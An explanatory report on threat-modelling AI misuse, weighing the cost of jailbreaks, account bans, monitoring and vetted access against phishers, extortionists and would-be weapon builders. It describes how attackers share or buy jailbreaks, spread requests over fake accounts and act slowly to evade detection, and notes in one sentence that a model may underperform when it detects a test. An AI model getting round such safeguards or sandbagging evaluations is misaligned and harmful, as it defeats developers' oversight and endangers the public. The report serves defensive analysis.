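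Interviews can uncover AI use that developers never noticed. But interviews depend on former members' memories, and they couldn't easily know how an attack would have gone without AI. Accounts of the study also disagree about its dates. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. If the earlier dates are right, most of the evidence concerns models much weaker than today's, with weaker safeguards.

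Other researchers expect less dramatic effects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This is compatible with Juelich's findings, since a group can use AI every day and get only slightly better at most of what it does.

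Less organised extremists have fewer resources. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen them share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who share a subscription to save a few dollars may well give up if they have to keep replacing banned accounts. But because they share prompts, only one of them has to find a jailbreak. A group with trainers and funds could both replace banned accounts and find jailbreaks.

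### Is ten hours of jailbreaking too little to matter?

Some people who study AI risk doubt that safeguards deter anyone serious about building a biological weapon. They argue that an expert can jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, a tiny part of such a project. Two people working full time for two years put in about 8,000 hours, so a ten-hour jailbreak would add about 0.125% to the work. Even a 1,000-hour jailbreak would add only about 12%.

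The argument is persuasive for a well-staffed group that includes someone good at jailbreaking. Such a group doesn't need a universal jailbreak, because it can work out how to get the particular answers it needs, one topic at a time.

The argument is less persuasive for people without that skill. The ten hours are how long an expert needs, and someone who has never jailbroken a model might need hundreds of hours or never succeed. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who set out to build a weapon, ten have the laboratory skill to finish, and safeguards turn away 90 of the 100. If laboratory skill is unrelated to jailbreaking skill, about one of the ten capable people gets through. If the ten capable people are also the ten who can beat the safeguards, all of them get through, and the safeguards have stopped only people who would have failed anyway.

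The answer is probably between these two cases, since studying biology doesn't teach people to jailbreak a model, but patience and resourcefulness help with both. The answer also changes as models improve. If a model could guide all 100 people to a working weapon, turning away 90 of them would prevent 90 attacks, even if the other ten were delayed by only a few hours.

Detection is a stronger reply than delay. A developer that blocked a jailbreak every month would force the two-year project to find 24 of them, which at ten hours each adds only 3% to the work. But each search also means sending many suspicious requests to a company that may be watching. Suppose a search takes 500 requests and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the police to the attacker. The chance of getting caught during one search is

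1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

and for two searches it is 63%. A fraudster loses a $20 account when a provider notices something, whereas the weapon builder could lose the whole project. Fixing jailbreaks quickly is therefore worth much more against such an attacker than the ten hours suggest, provided that developers watch for these searches and report what they find.

Nobody has published the real chance of arrest per request, and it may be far below one in a thousand. The attacker can also hide behind a stolen account, or buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one, though the seller may be an informer. The reply also fails if the attacker can privately run an open-weight model that is good enough for the project.

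Wrong answers from a jailbroken model are a bigger obstacle for a novice than for an experienced biologist, who might notice them. The least skilled attackers need a model most, because they have the fewest other ways to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Researchers have tested in a laboratory whether novices can turn a model's answers into working results.

### What novices gained from models without safeguards

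*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

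The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants got much of what an attacker would need a jailbreak to obtain. The trial therefore gives an idea of what a novice would gain by finding a jailbreak.

The novices gained little from AI that the trial could detect. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had it grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

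So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and models, but it doesn't show that there was no benefit.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions leave out.

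This weakens the claim that safeguards matter most against the least skilled attackers. Novices may need the most help from a model but also be the worst at using it. Similarly, the forum study found that AI coding tools were most useful to cybercriminals who could already program.

A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine their results into one finished product. But they worked only four hours a day and couldn't ask another person for help, while a determined attacker could work longer and recruit someone with experience.

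The bigger problem for a threat modeller in December 2026 is that the trial tested mid-2025 models. Participants had GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A modeller who applied the 5.2% completion rate to a current model would be assuming that more than a year of progress had made no difference.

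The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Someone with a year or two of training might recognise a wrong answer but still need help with the rest of the procedure. Such a person could gain more from a jailbreak than a novice or an expert, but may not know how to find one.

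## Putting the numbers together in a worked threat model

A threat modeller can combine the costs of the jailbreak, each request and each target in one calculation per attacker, then vary the inputs to see which matter. The examples below do this for a phisher, an extortionist and a group seeking mass harm. All the inputs are illustrative. The two discovery costs, $58 and $14,200, are Timm and colleagues' figures for the weakest and strongest models they tested, and the larger is a minimum.

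### A phisher and an extortionist

The phisher emails a million people, and a jailbroken model tailors each email in a single request. One recipient in 1,000 loses $200. The extortionist attacks ten firms, makes 1,000 requests for each, and gets $200,000 from one firm in ten. Apart from the jailbreak, each email costs 5 cents and each attack on a firm costs $5,000. If both pay $14,200 for a reusable jailbreak, they earn the same amount:

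Phisher: 1,000,000 × (0.1% × $200 − $0.05) − $14,200 = $135,800

Extortionist: 10 × (10% × $200,000 − $5,000) − $14,200 = $135,800

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Phisher's profit | Extortionist's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $135,800 | $135,800 |
| Discovery cost falls to $58 | $149,942 | $149,942 |
| Each request costs 20 cents more | −$64,200 | $133,800 |
| Each target needs 20 hours of new expert work at $100 an hour, and no jailbreak is reusable | about −$2 billion | $130,000 |

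Making the jailbreak 245 times cheaper raises each attacker's profit by only about 10%, because neither was spending much on it. A provider could add 20 cents to the cost of each request by banning a $20 account after every 100 requests. That would cost the phisher $200,000 and the extortionist $2,000, because the phisher makes a hundred times as many requests to earn the same money.

If every target needs new expert work, the phisher has to pay for 20 million hours, or about 10,000 experts working full time for a year. The extortionist needs 200 hours, which is five weeks' work for one expert, and earns only $5,800 less than with the reusable jailbreak.

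The need for skilled work therefore limits the scale of misuse only if the attacker has to pay for that work again for each target. Before the cost of a jailbreak, the phisher makes a profit of 15 cents per target, enough to pay for about five seconds of the expert's time. The extortionist makes $15,000 per firm, enough for 150 hours.

### Changing two inputs together

Changing one input at a time can hide how inputs combine. Suppose the developer blocks every jailbreak after 10,000 requests, so the phisher needs 100 of them. At $58 each, they cost $5,800, which only slightly reduces the campaign's profit. At $14,200 each, they cost $1.42 million, and the campaign loses $1.27 million. The discovery cost barely mattered when one jailbreak lasted for the whole campaign, but it determines whether the campaign is profitable when jailbreaks are short-lived. The extortionist still needs only one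 jailbreak because they make just 10,000 requests in total.

The discovery cost also matters more when margins are thin. In the larger of the phishing trials described earlier, 10% of people clicked on tailored AI emails. If one clicker in 376 pays, as in the Storm spam campaign, then 0.027% of recipients pay and the phisher takes in about $53,200, only $3,200 more than the emails cost. The phisher still makes a small profit if the jailbreak costs $58, but loses $11,000 if it costs $14,200. If 2.35% of clickers pay instead, the phisher makes more than $400,000 even with the expensive jailbreak. Since the true rate is unknown, a modeller should report both results.

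The two attackers also run different risks for the same average profit. The phisher expects 1,000 victims and will almost certainly get between 900 and 1,100. The extortionist expects one victim but has a 35% chance of getting none and losing $64,200. Someone who can't afford that loss may not try, even if the average profit is high.

These calculations assume that attackers have no adequate alternative to the protected model. If an open-weight model writes the emails equally well for the same 5 cents, the phisher switches to it and earns about $150,000, whatever the protected model's developer does. The extortionist has more reason to keep using the protected model if it is better, because each percentage point of success is worth $20,000 across ten firms. Spending $14,200 to jailbreak it is profitable if that raises the success rate from 9% to 10%.

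### A hundred people who want mass harm

For attackers who want mass harm, a threat modeller can estimate how many extra incidents the AI model causes:

expected added incidents = attempters × share who get past safeguards × added chance of success

The last term is how much the AI model adds to a person's chance of success. If the model raises that chance from 0.5% to 1%, the term is 0.5 percentage points.

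Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, of whom 90 are novices and ten are skilled. With no safeguards, the model adds 0.0001 to each novice's chance of causing an incident and 0.005 to each skilled person's. This adds 0.009 expected incidents from the novices and 0.05 from the skilled people. Safeguards that stop every novice but no skilled person would stop 90% of the people attempting an attack but reduce the added risk by only about 15%.

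The result changes completely if novices gain the most.

| Who gains most from the model | Added incidents from novices | Added incidents from skilled people | Total | Reduction from stopping every novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 15% |
| Novices | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 99.8% |

The unprotected model is almost eight times as dangerous if novices gain most as it is if skilled people do, but safeguards that stop novices remove nearly all of that danger. The same safeguards leave 50 times as much risk if skilled people gain most. A developer that reported only how many people its safeguards turned away would give the same figure in both cases.

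The figures in the first row would result from a model that doubled everyone's chances, if novices started at one in 10,000 and skilled people at one in 200. Doubling a tiny chance adds little. To produce the second row, a model would have to supply most of the skill that novices lack. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that mid-2025 models couldn't do that, but it doesn't show whether current models can.

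The evidence on skilled people is also limited. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Anthropic's trials with experts, in which AI help raised the scores of written protocols 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model may underperform if it detects a test. A written protocol is also far from a finished weapon. Because the evidence is so weak, a threat modeller should calculate both rows and say which decisions depend on the choice between them.

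### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The formula for mass harm assumes that each person either gets past the safeguards or doesn't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead treats safeguards as a delay. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its model, with safeguards, keeps expected harm below a set limit.

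Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each member has had answered after each hour of work. The rules favour the attackers, since team members can start with the easiest requests and use jailbreaks they find online. The developer tells members when it would have banned their accounts, rather than banning them, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. If a replacement takes six hours and a ban comes every 20 requests, bans add 30 hours to the time needed for 100 requests.

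The developer then feeds these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep going. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the AI model and for one with an unprotected version. The curve for the protected version follows from the red team's results:

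p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q the number a person makes per week, and E(r) the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Put simply, the attacker makes the same progress but gets there later. The added risk is R with the protected model minus R without any. (The published formula for risk without AI contains the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

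Suppose 20 people a year each spend 30 weeks on a project. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the chance is 3% after 20 weeks and 5% after 30. If getting past safeguards takes up a third of their time, 30 weeks of work brings only 20 weeks of progress, and each person's chance is 3%. The expected number of successes per year is 0.2 without AI, 1.0 with the unprotected model and 0.6 with the protected one. The safeguards halve the number of expected successes that AI adds, from 0.8 to 0.4 per year.

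How E(r) grows matters as much as how large it is. If every request needs a new jailbreak, E(r) keeps rising, and the delay grows with the size of the project. With a universal jailbreak, E(r) jumps once and then stays flat. If an expert needs ten hours to find one, a person working 40 hours a week loses a quarter of a week out of 30 weeks, and the expected number of successes falls only from 1.0 to about 0.99. In this model, safeguards that a reusable jailbreak can bypass give almost no protection until the developer blocks that jailbreak.

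Clymer and colleagues therefore also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, because novices need a long time to finish a project even with full help. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. This argument works only if the harm is slow. The attacker in Argentina whose AI agent broke into a healthcare organisation within 90 minutes would have finished well within the month, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. The argument also fails for open-weight models.

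Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They assume a fixed number of attempts per year, although a helpful model might encourage more people to try. They treat attempts as independent, although a shared jailbreak helps many people at once. The only burden they count in getting past safeguards is time, which leaves out the fear of arrest. A developer can choose pessimistic inputs to compensate, but if they are too pessimistic, the developer will restrict harmless models.

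The more serious limitation is that the safety case covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It relies on a separate claim that the model couldn't raise risk above the limit by helping anyone else. In the version of the mass-harm example where skilled people gain most, novices account for only 15% of the added risk, so even a flawless safety case for novices would leave out the other 85%.

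### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Cybercrime leaves more records than attempted mass harm, so its risk models can start from observed attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each,

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the total rises about fivefold, to $253 million. Modest help with all four factors can therefore matter more than a large improvement in one.

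The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they drew a random value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this thousands of times to get a distribution of total harm. AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was consistently the main cause.

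The weakest part is the source of the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to give about 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five imaginary experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human estimates implied increases in risk that were in some cases more than ten times those implied by the simulated estimates. AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, but this may partly be due to a flaw in the simulated estimates, whose ranges were narrower than those of the original figures, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

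Models like this one multiply the chances of success at each step of an attack, which can give a badly wrong estimate if the uncertainties are related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and point out that AI abilities tend to rise together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the modeller thinks AI's chance of success at each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of completing the attack is about 3% if the five uncertainties are unrelated, but about 30% if AI is either good at all five steps or bad at all five.

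Estimating every relationship between inputs directly would take a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* reduces this problem by tying the steps to the same benchmark scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which factors depend on which and how strongly. But a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and nobody has the data to estimate them reliably.

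*Toward Quantitative Modeling* assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, so its estimates of the number of attackers and their chance of success leave out the cost of a jailbreak. Once safeguards are strong enough to make a difference, it suggests multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Each scenario needs its own multiplier, because an extra 20 cents per request stops the phisher but takes only about 1.5% of the extortionist's profit.

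Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm from AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, below 1 for restricted access and potentially above 1 for open weights. They estimate, for illustration, that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cybercrime damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public access.

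That estimate starts from total cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every later figure scales with it. The access factors are the researchers' own guesses and assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware. If AI helped defenders prevent three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

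The 73% share has another problem that Anterola and colleagues don't address. They compare a world with the model to one without AI, but phishers can already use open-weight models. To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know how much more harm attackers could do with it than with the cheapest alternative they already have.

Some companies' risk limits refer directly to attackers' costs, which makes the limits easier to connect to a threat model. *Toward Risk Thresholds* cites the AI company Magic, whose threshold is a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. In the example above, cutting the extortionist's costs from $5,000 to $500 per firm adds $45,000 of profit from the same ten firms. The larger effect may be on which firms are worth attacking. At a 10% success rate, a firm has to be able to pay at least $50,000 to be worth a $5,000 attack, but only $5,000 to be worth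 a $500 one.

### Why the same method gives no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues also tried their method on biological weapons but didn't reach an estimate. There have been too few sophisticated attacks to say how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can still make estimates, but nobody can check them against past cases.

The attempt did show which measurements are missing. Most tests of AI models cover planning and laboratory knowledge, while the hardest steps are physical or depend on practical skill. Because a project fails if any essential step fails, a large improvement in planning may hardly change the overall chance of success. But attackers can often complete a step in more than one way, and a modeller who counts only one will underestimate the risk. If a step has three independent methods that each work 10%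 of the time, an attacker who can try all of them has a 27% chance of completing the step.

The three inputs in the mass-harm example have the same weakness. They help show that the answer depends on who gains most from the model, but the figure of 0.059 incidents isn't a forecast.

### Signs of a bad threat model

An average can hide rare but enormous harms. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cause $100,000 of damage and one causes $1 billion. The average is about $10 million, but a modeller with records of only 50 attacks has a 60% chance of missing the large one, in which case they would put the average at $100,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* acknowledges that it probably handles such extremes poorly, because it asks experts for typical values and ranges. A threat model should also give the chance that harm exceeds some very high level, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion.

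Figures from an old AI model go out of date as quickly as prices do. When *Toward Quantitative Modeling* came out in December 2025, its estimate for current AI assumed a model that solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models scored around 93%. They also describe a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had completed it before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A threat model written in February 2026 could have put the chance of success at zero and been badly wrong within two months.

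Even an up-to-date result may be less precise than it looks. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. The success rate also rises with the amount of computing the tester allows, so a threat model should state that amount along with the result.

Another common mistake is to read a lower bound, such as the $14,200 in the examples, as the price a skilled attacker would pay. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. If that took 40 hours at $100 an hour, it cost $4,000. The difference hardly affects the phisher or the extortionist, who would each earn about $10,000 more. But a threat model that used $14,200 would wrongly count a skilled attacker with a budget of $5,000 as stopped.

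Jackson and colleagues warn that a risk model covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so the sum of their risks probably understates the total risk. The sum is still useful for comparing threats, but it can't show that an AI model is safe.

Cost figures are also misleading when they refer to the wrong unit. After Anthropic described a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system OpenBSD, people began talking about a "$20,000 bug". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* explains that a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most $417 to $833 on average, not counting the cost of checking whether it was useful. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker would have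 to pay for the failed runs too, so $50 is far too low for a threat model.

### When to revise the model

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model. The participants generally thought that, in addition to any scheduled updates, new evidence should prompt one, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption. To notice such a failure, the modeller needs a list of assumptions, each with its evidence and a level of confidence.

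It also helps to write down how far each input has to move before the conclusion changes. For the phisher and the extortionist, the table gives the value of each input at which profit reaches zero if the others stay the same.

| Input | Phisher breaks even at | Extortionist breaks even at | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery cost | $150,000 | $150,000 | A new jailbreaking tool, stronger safeguards |
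| Extra cost per request | 13.6 cents | $13.58 | Account prices, faster bans |
| Share of targets who pay | 0.032% | 3.2% | A more capable model, better defences among targets |
| Gain per victim | $64.20 | $64,200 | Bank controls, victims who refuse to pay |

If jailbreaks cost $5,000 instead of $14,200, the conclusion wouldn't change for either attacker. If stolen accounts became so cheap that bans added only 10 cents per request instead of 20, the phisher's loss would become a profit of $35,800, so the modeller should revise the cost of bans as soon as such a drop is reported.

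The release of a capable open-weight model requires a bigger revision, because the cost of running the model replaces the costs of the jailbreak and the accounts. For mass harm, the most important new evidence would be a trial showing that novices now succeed at tasks they used to fail. That result could move the threat model from the first row of its table to the second, where the unprotected model is far more dangerous and stopping novices removes almost all of the added risk.

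## Choosing defences by the cost they raise

In the worked example, adding 20 cents to the cost of each request made phishing unprofitable but barely affected the extortionist. Before choosing a defence, a threat modeller should therefore ask which cost it changes and whether that cost matters to the attacker.

| Defence | What it changes | Against mass misuse | Against targeted misuse | If the attacker doesn't want money |
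|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifiers | Discovery cost, and cost per use if more attempts fail | Weak once people share a reusable jailbreak | Weak if the target is valuable | Stops people with too little skill or money |
| Fast patching | Useful life | Strong | Weak, as the attack may finish first | Helps against long projects |
| Bans, identity checks, rate limits | Cost per use | Strong if accounts are expensive | Weak | Weak, unless identity checks lead to arrests |
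| Monitoring across accounts | Cost per use, risk of exposure | Strong | Moderate | Strong if it leads to arrests |
| Access for vetted users only | Who can get the ability | Strong until another model has it | Same | Same |
| Action on payments | Gain per victim | Strong | Depends on how victims pay | None |
| Faster software repair | Share of targets open to attack | Strong against hacking | Moderate | Works against hacking |

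### Stronger classifiers

Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If every attempt has the same chance of working, an attacker needs about 23 attempts on average to get an answer, up from 1.2, so the cost per answer rises about 20-fold. The classifiers also increased computing by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

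The next version is much cheaper, adding about 1% to computing costs. A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak.

At $100 an hour, that testing would cost $170,000, which is more than the $150,000 at which both the phisher and the extortionist break even. But one skilled attacker might need far fewer hours than a whole team, and if ten attackers split the cost, each pays $17,000 and still makes a large profit. Making jailbreaks expensive to find protects best when something else limits how long, or how widely, attackers can use them.

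### Fast patching

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests a day and pays $200 to replace each blocked jailbreak. If the developer takes two weeks to block each jailbreak, replacements add 1.4 cents to the cost of a request, compared with 20 cents if the developer takes one day.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a single example. They had a language model write 1,000 variations on each example and trained a classifier to recognise them. New jailbreaks of the same type then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Versions altered to get around the defence succeeded less than 1/15 as often, which would raise a cost per use of 42 cents to more than $6.30. The classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Using the variations cut the average success rate from 12% to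 about 1.3%.

The experiment used 2024 models and assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but a developer can't patch a private jailbreak it never notices. Fixes can also take longer in practice than in a laboratory test. Anthropic announced its fix for the Amazon researchers' technique 18 days after the government imposed export controls. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one.

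Patching doesn't stop an attacker who has already finished, and one who needs 500 requests and sends 1,000 a day finishes in half a day. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm. They expect it to work better when each failure does little damage or when the attacker needs a long series of exchanges.

### Bans, identity checks and rate limits

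The earlier examples assumed that a banned account costs $20 to replace, but fake accounts can be much cheaper. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge for the phone verification needed to open an account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

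The table shows how much bans add to the cost of a request at different account prices. The price of the identity-checked account is invented.

| Account | Price | Added cost per request, ban after 100 requests | Added cost per request, ban after 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | 0.26 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | 4.9 cents | 49 cents |
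| Identity-checked account | $100 | $1 | $10 |

The phisher would break even if each request cost an extra 13.6 cents. If accounts cost 26 cents, the developer would have to ban each one after its first request to eliminate the profit. Bans therefore deter mass misuse only if accounts are expensive or the developer detects misuse almost immediately.

An account probably costs more than these prices. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21% of the time. At that success rate and the average US price, each working account would cost $1.24. An attacker who wants paid access to an AI model may also need a working payment card.

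The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. Such rules help little if an attacker can register an account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it anywhere. Checking identity directly should raise the price further, though people sell verified accounts too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one shop that asked between £5 and €300 for high-trust Google advertising accounts and another that sold TikTok accounts labelled as having passed a real-name check, though these listings don't prove that the accounts work.

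*System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Replacing all 11.4 million at 26 cents each would cost about $3 million. The total doesn't show how many accounts were dangerous, because it includes bans for other violations, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

The effectiveness of rate limits also depends on the price of accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, someone who wants to make a million requests in ten days needs 1,000 accounts. These would cost $260 at the US verification price, or $100,000 at $100 each. The extortionist, who makes 10,000 requests, needs ten accounts and would pay $1,000 even at the higher price.

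### Monitoring and how attackers respond

A mass attacker can stay under the limit on any one account by spreading requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people who copy the abilities of its models often use thousands of fake accounts. But accounts opened by the same people tend to resemble one another, so a developer that compares them can ban the whole set.

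Researchers tried this on Twitter after buying about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers for some $5,000, or 4 cents each. They trained software to recognise accounts that sellers had registered in the same way, and it found millions. Immediately after Twitter suspended those accounts, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived suspended. If nearly all had worked before, a working account then cost ten times as much. Two weeks later, only 50% arrived suspended, so a working account cost twice the original price. The sellers had probably changed how they registered accounts, and AI developers should expect to keep updating their detection too.

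Attackers can also slow down to look more like ordinary users. This would greatly delay a mass attacker, who would need almost three years to make a million requests at 1,000 a day. It would barely delay a group with a two-year weapons project, which could spread 500 requests over the whole period and average less than one a day. To catch that group, a developer has to keep records for a long time and connect requests that look harmless on their own.

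An attacker can also switch to a model that nobody monitors, so a drop in suspicious requests after a wave of bans may mean that attackers have moved elsewhere.

### How layers hold up as attempts multiply

Developers usually combine several defences because each one sometimes fails. Cheap automation multiplies the number of attempts, which might seem to guarantee that one eventually gets through. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines this problem for computer networks. Suppose an attack has to get past n defences, and each fails with probability p. If N attacks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

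1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds at about one in 1,000. Against five million attacks, 27 such defences would do the same. A millionfold increase in attacks therefore requires less than three times as many defences.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Each attacker keeps trying until a defence breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. But every attempt has a chance d of detection. A defender who detects an attacker removes them and repairs all the defences. The chance that one attacker breaks everything undetected is

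(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

where the exponent is the average number of failed attempts before all the defences are broken. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% detection rate and 100,000 attackers, the chance of even one breach is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts it to about one in 100 million.

A small drop in the detection rate has an equally large effect. If attackers slow down enough to halve the rate to 2.5%, a breach is almost certain, and on average about 73 of the 100,000 attackers get through. Lohn notes that attackers often act slowly to avoid alerts. A threat modeller who relies on this kind of calculation therefore needs a good estimate of the detection rate for slow, careful attackers rather than an average over all attackers.

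Two of Lohn's assumptions fit jailbreaks poorly. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but people publish and sell jailbreaks. He also assumes, in the first formula, that defences fail independently. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time let through one attack in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same attacks get past all three. Layers should be less likely to fail together if each uses different information, such as the request, the account's history or the user's identity. Anthropic found some evidence for this when its check of the model's internal activity and its separate classifier caught different attacks.

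### Access for vetted users

A developer can also offer a capability only to people it has checked. In April 2026, about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to open its own cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic explained that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

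Access soon widened. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that applicants had to meet security criteria. The new groups came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

By October, security professionals could apply for newer Mythos models through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three levels of access:

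| Level | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Users per organisation | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, checking flaws, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

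Individuals have to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work before it can get Red Team access. A criminal could set up such a firm, but it would take a year and leave a trail of documents.

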